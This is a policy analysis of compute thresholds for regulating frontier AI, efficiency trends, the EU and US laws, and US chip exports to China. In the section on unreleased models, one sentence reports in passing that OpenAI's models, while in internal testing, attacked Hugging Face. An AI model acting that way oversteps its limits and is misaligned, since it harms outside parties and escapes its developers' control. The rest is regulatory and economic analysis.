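Epoch AI explains this by OpenAI's focus on the later stages of training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. Better reinforcement learning then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later stages could match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later stages. OpenAI lacked the time and data to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

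This counts against two of Heim and Koessler's judgements, though both were reasonable in 2024. They advised regulators to count only pre-training, because later stages usually added only about 1% more compute. They also expected improvements made after pre-training to be too small to match the gains from a generation of scaling. The AI Act's recitals count the later stages too, which has turned out to be the better approach.

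Compute can still identify the frontier models despite GPT-5, because a threshold only has to lie below all the leading models, not rank them correctly. A threshold just under GPT-4.5's compute would have missed GPT-5, but one ten times lower would have caught both if GPT-5 used at least a tenth as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected the exception to be temporary, since developers couldn't keep expanding the later stages of training so quickly without increasing their total compute.

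Training compute is therefore good enough for finding the most advanced models, provided that the threshold is well below the largest training runs and the count includes every stage of training. A threshold that low will also flag more models that are less advanced, but testing can rule those out. The threshold will have to keep rising as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and most of them will be well behind the leaders. Compute would stop being a useful filter if developers began to match the best models with, say, a hundredth of their compute, because a threshold low enough to include those developers would include too many others.

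### Finding every model with a dangerous ability

A threshold does much worse if legislators want it to find every model with a particular ability, such as building a working exploit, because the training compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of two to six each year. If it improves threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP of training today will take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, or about 4.6 × 10²² if it improves sixfold.

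Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, arrived at a central estimate of six. Their model is

capability = k ln C + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. Compute and methods usually improve together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same methods throughout a family and changed only the scale. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But k differed between the families, and the resulting estimates ranged from 1, which means no improvement, to 50.

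*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several other estimates. In one, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, an improvement of 2.7 times a year. Another, based on the falling price of running open-weight models, is 3.2 times a year, with a 90% interval from about 1.5 to 6.8. The lowest, about 1.09 times a year, counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models.

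| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Compute needed in three years for an ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times | improvements that don't depend on scale | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.7 times | language models, 2012–2023 | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| 3.2 times | prices of running open-weight models | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 50 times | Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

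The lowest figure, if correct, would greatly weaken the case against thresholds. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the past gain came from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones, chiefly the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer. An earlier study put the efficiency gain over a decade at 22,000-fold. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold. The rate measured on the largest models may therefore not hold as smaller models acquire the same abilities.

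Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall at a much lower score, which suggests that small models have nonetheless improved quickly. The results may be compatible, because better data and distillation can raise a small model's test scores without any change in its design. It hardly matters to a regulator whether data, distillation or design made a small model dangerous.

A hypothetical example shows how such rates affect a threshold. Suppose that a typical model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to acquire a dangerous ability, and that the law covers models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose also that efficiency varies between models as much as Mertens and colleagues found, and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The number of models at each level of compute stays the same, while efficiency triples every year.

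| Training compute | Number of models | With the ability now | With the ability in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1,000 | 1 | 183 |
| 10²⁴ | 200 | 11 | 151 |
| 10²⁵ | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The threshold works fairly well at first, catching 29 of the 41 dangerous models along with 21 harmless ones. Three years later it no longer catches any harmless models, but it misses 87% of the dangerous ones, catching only 50 of 384.

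The threshold begins to miss more than half of them after about ten months if efficiency triples each year, after about six months if it improves sixfold, and after about ten years if it improves by 9% a year. Whether a threshold works for this use therefore depends heavily on the rate of improvement, and published estimates of that rate fall on both sides of any reasonable break-even value.

Other evidence makes the slow rates hard to believe for most abilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that any ability that appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. In hacking, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on at least one test within five months. That comparison doesn't show how much compute Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, so it is weaker evidence about efficiency than about how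 fast abilities spread.

Some harmful abilities require little compute. *Small models, big threats* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models with only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. In another experiment, people recognised fake speech only about 60% of the time, and one of the programs that produced it had fewer than 10 million parameters. A threshold meant for frontier models could not cover systems this small, and one low enough to do so would also cover a large part of ordinary AI research.

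Training compute thresholds also miss abilities that come from using more compute at inference. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 10% of its attempts and a program can check whether an exploit works. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.5%. Someone who can pay for those attempts can therefore find an exploit reliably, even though the model's training compute hasn't changed and a single test would have rated the ability as unreliable.

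*The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could restrain dangerous AI, says that training compute thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models that can be trained below the threshold remain harmless. More efficient training undermines the second condition because developers can build more capable models without crossing the threshold, even if they all report their compute honestly.

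Training compute is therefore a poor way to find every model with a given dangerous ability, except for a short time after the ability first appears. A threshold can still give a warning, since the first models with the ability will probably be large. If tests find the ability in these models, the regulator should expect smaller models to have it within months or a few years, and can start on measures that don't depend on identifying each model, such as screening DNA orders or patching software.

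Relying on a threshold for longer would require evidence that the compute needed for the particular dangerous ability was falling by only about 10% a year. Average test scores can't provide that evidence, so researchers would have to test successive generations of small models for the ability, after removing their refusals and giving them plenty of inference compute. Those tests would also directly identify which small models are dangerous.

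## Where to set a compute threshold and what else to measure

Compute is more useful for identifying the most advanced models than for identifying every dangerous one, so a legal threshold ought to sit near the frontier. Legislators disagree about where that is. The European Union uses 10²⁵ FLOP, while the main American measures use 10²⁶. The better number depends on how many models each covers, what compliance costs, how much harm a missed model could do, and how much ability developers can add after the initial training. It also depends on what the law requires of developers above the threshold, since a number far too low for expensive duties may be suitable for a short notification.

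### What each threshold triggers

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The term means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California then used the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and applied the heavier duties only to developers above a set revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has a similar revenue test and takes effect in January 2027.

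| Measure | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | tell the government about training runs, the security of the weights and safety tests |
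| California's SB 53 | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| California's SB 53, heavier duties | the same developers, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | also publish a safety framework and follow it, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | large developers, with the same revenue figure | publish safety protocols, report safety incidents within 72 hours |

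The European duties apply in addition to those for every general-purpose model. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the general duties as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, and this year's amendments to the Act didn't postpone the rules for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review notes.

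Europe therefore imposes expensive duties at the lower compute threshold, while the American measures mostly require disclosure at the higher one. If cost were the only consideration, it would make more sense to require disclosure at the lower threshold and expensive duties at the higher one.

Neither number works well for an unreleased model. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary, points out that the European definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. OpenAI's models were still in internal testing when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so it is unclear whether the European duties applied to them. Illinois has tried to cover earlier stages by naming development as well as deployment in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. But according to 虎嗅网, the main disclosure duties in the American state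 laws still begin at deployment. The states oversee training indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits.

### How many models each number captures

No complete count of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP exists, because most developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, forecast the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Its confidence intervals ran from 25 models at the lowest point to 2,007 at the highest, too wide a range for a regulator to plan its staffing around. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in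 the coming months.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will be above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will be above 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues think a regulator should aim to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ because the current one would capture many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

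That would help, but not for long. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, growth would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold within 17 to 20 months. European negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, so a threshold that had kept pace since then would be close to 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. Because growth isn't that regular (GPT-5 probably used less compute than its predecessor), there is reason to review the threshold often instead of writing a schedule of increases into law.

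Regulators could also define the threshold relative to the frontier, for example as a tenth of the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a rule like this would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is about what Erben and colleagues want. But developers would struggle to plan, because a rival's announcement could change their legal position in the middle of a training run. A leading company could also time its announcements to move the threshold.

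Erben and colleagues therefore prefer reviews twice a year, with a permanent expert body watching for developments in between. Each review would set the threshold high enough to allow for about a doubling of compute before the next review. They would not lower the threshold just because smaller models had caught up with last year's abilities, since that would bring in many old models. Other rules should deal with those abilities as they spread.

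### Whether the Commission has moved

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which doesn't require reopening the whole law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (MLex, 2025) reports that the independent experts who had drafted the risk-related parts of the EU's code of practice also asked for a higher threshold. Their support is more telling, because they had no local firms to protect and had just spent months writing the duties that the threshold triggers.

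In February 2026 the Commission listed the threshold review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and it doesn't appear to have adopted one since.

The same note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. This is worrying because a higher threshold is safe only if the Commission can designate the dangerous models that fall below it. To do that, it needs workable criteria and people to apply them. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) had already described the Commission as under-resourced. Raising the threshold would free some staff for designations, but they would still need workable criteria.

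### What counts as training compute

A compute threshold is only as precise as the rules for counting compute. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They exclude abandoned experiments because the results contribute more to general knowledge than to one model.

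AlphaGo Zero, a system DeepMind trained to play the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second condition matters. Choosing each move took about 540 times as much computation as learning from it, so a rule that counted only the learning would have covered less than 1% of the total. Language models increasingly learn in a similar way, through reinforcement learning.

The developer would then estimate the total in two ways, once from the model's size and training data and once from the number of chips, how long they ran and how busy they were. The two estimates typically differ by a factor of about 1.4. If they were 8.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 10²⁶ threshold would cover the model by one method and exempt it by the other. Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 1.01 × 10²⁶, so the law would cover the model.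 Developers could skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for it.

Deciding which compute to count matters more than measuring it precisely, because an error of 20% or even 40% makes little difference when the candidate thresholds are ten times apart. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. They argue that such data works much like human writing and that nobody can reliably audit where it came from. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Two developers could therefore follow different readings in good faith and report very different totals for similar models.

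Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between compute and capability is weakening. DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning, which Erben and colleagues say they would not have predicted a year earlier. They think compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept the same base models and improved them through later training with little extra compute. They saw no sign of this when they wrote. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the expert group's work ended in June 2025, was a partial move in that direction.

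### How a capable model can stay below the line

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four kinds of technique that can raise a model's abilities without a matching rise in its recorded training compute: fine-tuning, reusing what another model has learned, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more compute at inference. Developers have good commercial reasons to use all four, so a model can end up below the threshold without anyone trying to avoid the law.

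Counting the compute used to modify a model after its original training helps with some of this. California adds compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. In 2025 the Commission's AI Office proposed applying the systemic-risk duties to companies that modify someone else's model if the modification alone used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the office assumed no existing modification was that large. But neither approach can do much about a big improvement that takes very little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a standard mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute.

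Distillation is harder to account for. Under the proposed counting rules, the student model's total includes the compute that the teacher model uses to guide it, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. Adding the teacher's full training compute would also be wrong, because a weak model distilled from a strong one would then count as a frontier model. Expansion raises a similar problem. If a developer builds one large model out of ten that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, Erben and colleagues would record only the compute of the largest component, 10²⁵, not the sum of 10²⁶. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way, though they have no evidence that anyone does.

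No rule about training can cover the compute that people use after a model's release. The European Commission's power to designate individual models is more useful here, because the Commission can consider what a model does. Its guidance says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how large the gap can be. Counting only the parameters in use, its base model, DeepSeek V3, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If later training made up a fifth of R1's total training compute, the total was about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold of 10²⁵ and about a twenty-fourth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. An analysis by Pinsent Masons quotes the view that DeepSeek had shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that regulators should therefore add benchmarks to the threshold. On this estimate,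 R1 falls below both thresholds, which suggests that the choice between them has more to do with the regulator's workload than with covering efficient models.

### Lowering the number

Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10²⁴ would catch models like R1, but it would also cause more false alarms. For many kinds of misuse, however, no threshold would work. In *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research organisation, simulated the computing needs of several harmful campaigns, including disinformation, sexual extortion and fraud with cloned voices. Nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware, and they needed less computation than ordinary business and academic work. Lowering the threshold would therefore catch that legitimate work before it caught the campaigns, whereas near the frontier it reduces misses with only a few more false alarms.

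Puri's result is mainly about the compute needed to carry out crimes that people can already commit with small models. A lower training threshold could still be useful against new abilities that first appear in large models, such as help with a biological weapon. But the result means a government worried about extortion or cloned voices should spend its effort on banks, telephone networks and police work.

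### Revenue, reach and measured ability

California's revenue test works reasonably well as a measure of whether a developer can afford the law's duties. Accountants can check revenue, and a developer can't lower it by distilling a model or moving compute from training to inference. But revenue doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, so it would be a poor substitute for compute. It would cover every large company that trained a harmless model. The test also misses a company with billions of dollars from investors and no sales. Under SB 53, such a company would still have to publish a report with each frontier model and disclose critical incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. Exempting it because of its revenue the previous year is hard to justify if the concern is that a model could help kill many people.

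The number of users is relevant to different harms, ones that even a less advanced model can cause. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, note that the AI Act presumes a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it. The Commission must consider this when it decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues are concerned with small effects that add up across millions of conversations. For example, a popular assistant with a slight political bias could shift public opinion, and one that repeats false claims about the climate could mislead many people.

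Röttger and colleagues consider these harms less severe than the possible misuse of frontier models, but think they are almost certainly happening already and say they take different methods to find and reduce than misuse does. Reach is therefore a good reason to check a popular model for bias, but it doesn't help much in finding models that can build exploits, because a single user may be enough to do the damage. Measuring reach also comes too late for an open-weight release, because people start using the model only after the developer can no longer recall it.

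Measured ability comes closest to what legislators care about, and it is the only one of these measures that could have caught R1 for its capabilities. But tests come late and cost money. They can also understate a model's ability, because developers may not try hard to get the best performance out of it when a good result means more regulation. Public benchmarks could at least help narrow down which models to investigate. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, to detect false reports. The same check would also find developers who reported honestly but had become very efficient.

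### What the experts agreed on

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). They reported the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a paper from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative.

| Statement about training compute | Average agreement |
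|---|---|
| Compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks | 1.20 |
| Developers above the threshold should carry out more risk assessments | 0.97 |
| They should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| Compute should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

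The statement about defining some thresholds by compute divided the surveyed experts the most. Yet they were fairly favourable to using compute as a first filter, which is also what most defenders of compute thresholds want. The experts seem to have disagreed more about whether to have these thresholds at all than about how to use them.

The averages also don't show how responses differed by sector. Private-sector respondents slightly opposed using compute to identify systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). The two groups split similarly over separate thresholds for open models. Companies would bear the cost of the extra scrutiny, and they also know more about how models gain ability, so either could explain the difference. Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, which is too few to tell.

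The experts preferred thresholds based on capabilities (1.13), but they agreed even more strongly that current tests make such thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). They answered before DeepSeek released R1, and some might now consider compute a less useful measure.

### What a cheap first filter saves

The best threshold depends on what it triggers, and a hypothetical example shows how much. Suppose 200 models were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and four of them are dangerous. Full duties cost $5 million per model and prevent all the harm a dangerous model would do. Alternatively, the threshold could trigger only a notification and a short test, which together cost $100,000 per model. The test catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flags one in ten harmless ones. Only developers whose models fail the test must then meet the full duties.

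| Rule for the 200 models | Total cost | Dangerous models caught (average) | Cost per dangerous model caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| no duties (threshold at 10²⁶) | 0 | 0 | – |
| notification and short test, full duties after a failure | $136 million | 3.6 | $38 million |
| full duties for all (threshold at 10²⁵) | $1 billion | 4 | $250 million |

If a dangerous model would do less than $38 million of harm, the regulator should leave all 200 alone. Full duties for everybody catch 0.4 more dangerous models than the short test and cost an extra $864 million, so they are worth it only if each missed model would do more than about $2.2 billion of harm. Between those two values, the low threshold with cheap duties is best. The range is so wide that a legislator can choose this option without a good estimate of the harm.

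The calculation also leaves out the greater burden that the full duties would place on small developers, which is a reason to favour the short test. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the bottom of the range, costs $7 million. Duties costing $5 million would add about 70% to that, but only about 7% to the cost of a run at the top of the range if the price per operation were the same. Some small developers might stop training models at the bottom of the range.

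But a notification prevents nothing if nobody reads it. In August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Publishing a summary is one of the easiest duties in the Act to meet, and the AI Office still had to enforce it. A regulator that couldn't follow up on 200 notifications would do better with a higher threshold.

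Europe could move towards the middle option without changing its 10²⁵ threshold. Article 52 already lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. Bertuzzi reports that some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, have called for a mechanism to rebut the presumption. If the Commission accepted a good result on a short independent test as grounds for an exemption, the current threshold would work much like a first filter.

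Improving the test may be better than imposing full duties on everyone, even for models that could help start a pandemic and might do far more than $2.2 billion of harm. If the test caught 99 dangerous models in 100 at the same cost and false-alarm rate, full duties for all would be worth the extra money only if a missed model would do at least about $22 billion of harm. To reach that standard, testers would probably have to modify the model first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

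## How much selling advanced chips to China would speed its AI developers

A government can also limit access to computing power before anyone trains a model, by blocking chip sales. The United States has to decide whether Nvidia may sell chips such as the H200 to China. The H200 is a generation older than the Blackwell chips that Nvidia can't sell there. Blocking sales might keep Chinese developers further behind, but allowing them would earn American companies money and might take customers from Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips.

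The decision on chip sales depends on whether a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese developers back and how many comparable chips China can make itself. It also depends on whether imports would replace Huawei's chips or add to them, and whether anyone would use a longer American lead.

### From the 2022 controls to December 2026

Washington first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market that it began selling in late 2023, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). The Trump administration briefly banned the H20 in 2025 and then reversed the ban. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* reports that the H200 has roughly twice the H20's performance. The government had not approved the H200 for China before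 December 2025, when President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, but congressional negotiators left it out of the annual defence bill that month, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025).

In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such chips and began judging each application separately. The conditions included a limit on shipments to China of half the quantity that went to American customers, and a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

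Few chips arrived at first. The department had cleared about ten Chinese companies by May, but in July a senior official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

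The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule against Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres. Congress was preparing to go further with three bills that had not yet become law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach them to the new defence package.

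The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the act, as introduced, would also give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. The Match Act would push allied countries to stop selling China the equipment for making advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. The 18-month ban is aimed at Blackwell-class chips, so someone would still have to decide whether to allow sales of the H200.

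### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

Suppose a follower always has 1/R of the leader's compute, and the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present compute after

lag = ln R / ln g

If a developer has a tenth of its rival's compute and both grow their compute fivefold a year, it lags by ln 10 / ln 5, or 1.4 years. If better methods also triple what both can do with each operation every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lag falls to ln 10 / ln 15, or 0.85 years (about ten months).

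The shorter figure assumes that the follower learns each new method as soon as the leader does, but developers keep many of their methods secret. If the follower's methods instead lag by as much as its models do, it will match the leader's present model using the leader's present methods, and so will need as much raw compute as the leader has now. Getting that much compute takes 1.4 years. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should therefore be between 10 and 17 months behind, depending on how fast methods spread.

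The same formula shows what sales would do.

| Sales raise Chinese compute by | Lag shortens by, if methods spread at once | Lag shortens by, if methods spread only as fast as models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 50% | 1.8 months | 3.0 months |
| 100% | 3.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 200% | 4.9 months | 8.2 months |

Doubling China's compute saves it the same number of months regardless of how much it started with relative to the American total, whether a fifth or a twentieth.

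But sales have to keep growing to have a lasting effect. If Chinese compute would grow fivefold a year anyway, a single delivery that doubled it today would add only 20% to next year's total and 4% to the following year's. Letting the H200s in Hong Kong through once would matter much less than a permanent policy of selling.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

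The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On CAISI's tests, the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models that were two months old. It nearly matched the best American model in mathematics, but scored 46% against 79% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning and 44% against 78% on a private programming test. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, which makes it less likely that the choice of tests produced the gap. In a second 2026 assessment, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

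Estimates of the lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3 vary much more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) measured it in several ways. The model was less than two months behind on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis that gives a lot of weight to agents and short programming tasks. A preliminary score on Epoch AI's index put it four to five months behind.

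scaling01 also looked ahead, asking how long China would take to match the best American model of the day, Claude Mythos Preview, and extrapolated Chinese progress to get an answer of 11 months.

| Measured by | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | the best since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| scaling01, with the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
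| scaling01, with Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, forecast of when China matches Mythos Preview | not yet released | 11 months (8.7 to 14.4) |

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap between American and Chinese AI has "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). But a small percentage lead can represent months of progress. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7 points, or about 5%, below GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI calculates elsewhere that the top American score on that index rises by 14 points a year, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was about six months behind.

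It is harder to tell whether the gap is changing. CAISI's results show it widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding steady, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out. British tests of hacking ability show open-weight models, most of them Chinese, catching up. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

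### Why the lag is shorter than the compute ratio implies

Most of these measurements fall below the 10 to 17 months that the formula gives. The difference is clearer for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a fifth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which was then more than two and a half years old, and a sixteenth of what it calls a speculative estimate for GPT-5. For a 16-fold disadvantage in compute, the formula gives a lag of 12 to 21 months. But OpenAI's o3, the first American model to score higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, was less than seven months old at the time.

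The lag may be short because methods improve faster than the formula assumes. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that efficiency grows sixfold each year. At that rate, a tenth of the compute gives a lag of eight months, which matches CAISI's measurement, so faster progress may fully explain the short lag. Chinese developers can take many of these improvements from published research. If faster progress is the main reason, compute still matters, but each additional chip saves less time. Doubling Chinese compute would save about two and a half months instead of three.

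Distillation could also account for some of it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that Chinese developers have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy the outputs of American models, and that OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. All three compete with the companies they accuse. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the early allegations against DeepSeek resurfaced after others had rebutted them. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from copying.

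scaling01 looked for signs of it in the rate of progress and found that leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025. That would fit large-scale distillation, but it would also fit heavy training on the skills that well-known benchmarks test. Following is also easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works.

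Chips may remain just as important to developers that use distillation. In experiments on small models, Javaheri and colleagues got the best results by distilling a stronger model and then applying reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. A developer with more chips could get more out of the outputs it has copied. They also found that an attacker can learn a lot from the summaries of a model's reasoning that American companies show users, so distillation will be hard to prevent without making the models less useful to everyone.

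The true compute ratio may also be smaller than it looks, because some Chinese companies train on smuggled or rented foreign chips. Legal sales would then add a smaller percentage to the compute they already have. Benchmark effects have the opposite implication for policy. If developers concentrate on public tests, the real gap is longer than the scores suggest, and the compute shortage may be hurting Chinese developers more than it seems.

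### Whether Chinese developers are short of chips

Anthropic reports that leading Chinese laboratories name scarce compute as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". When the November rule on overseas data centres came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

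Executives who want chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but their companies have acted as if it were real. They bought $2.4 billion of older-generation chips in one quarter. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, in The Korea Times, reports that after the bills gained support in Congress, the companies tried to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad before the rules tightened. The H200, a Hopper chip, is also less outdated than one might expect from its age. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips ran mainly on Hopper chips, according to an estimate that Asianet Newsable cites.

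The chips are used to run models as well as train them, so they determine how many copies of a model a country can run, and how fast. scaling01 points out that in a real conflict it would matter whether a country had a million new chips or only older ones, even if its best model were just as good. H200s could therefore help China's companies and army a good deal without changing the measured lag. They would also help Chinese hospitals and manufacturers, which few people want to prevent.

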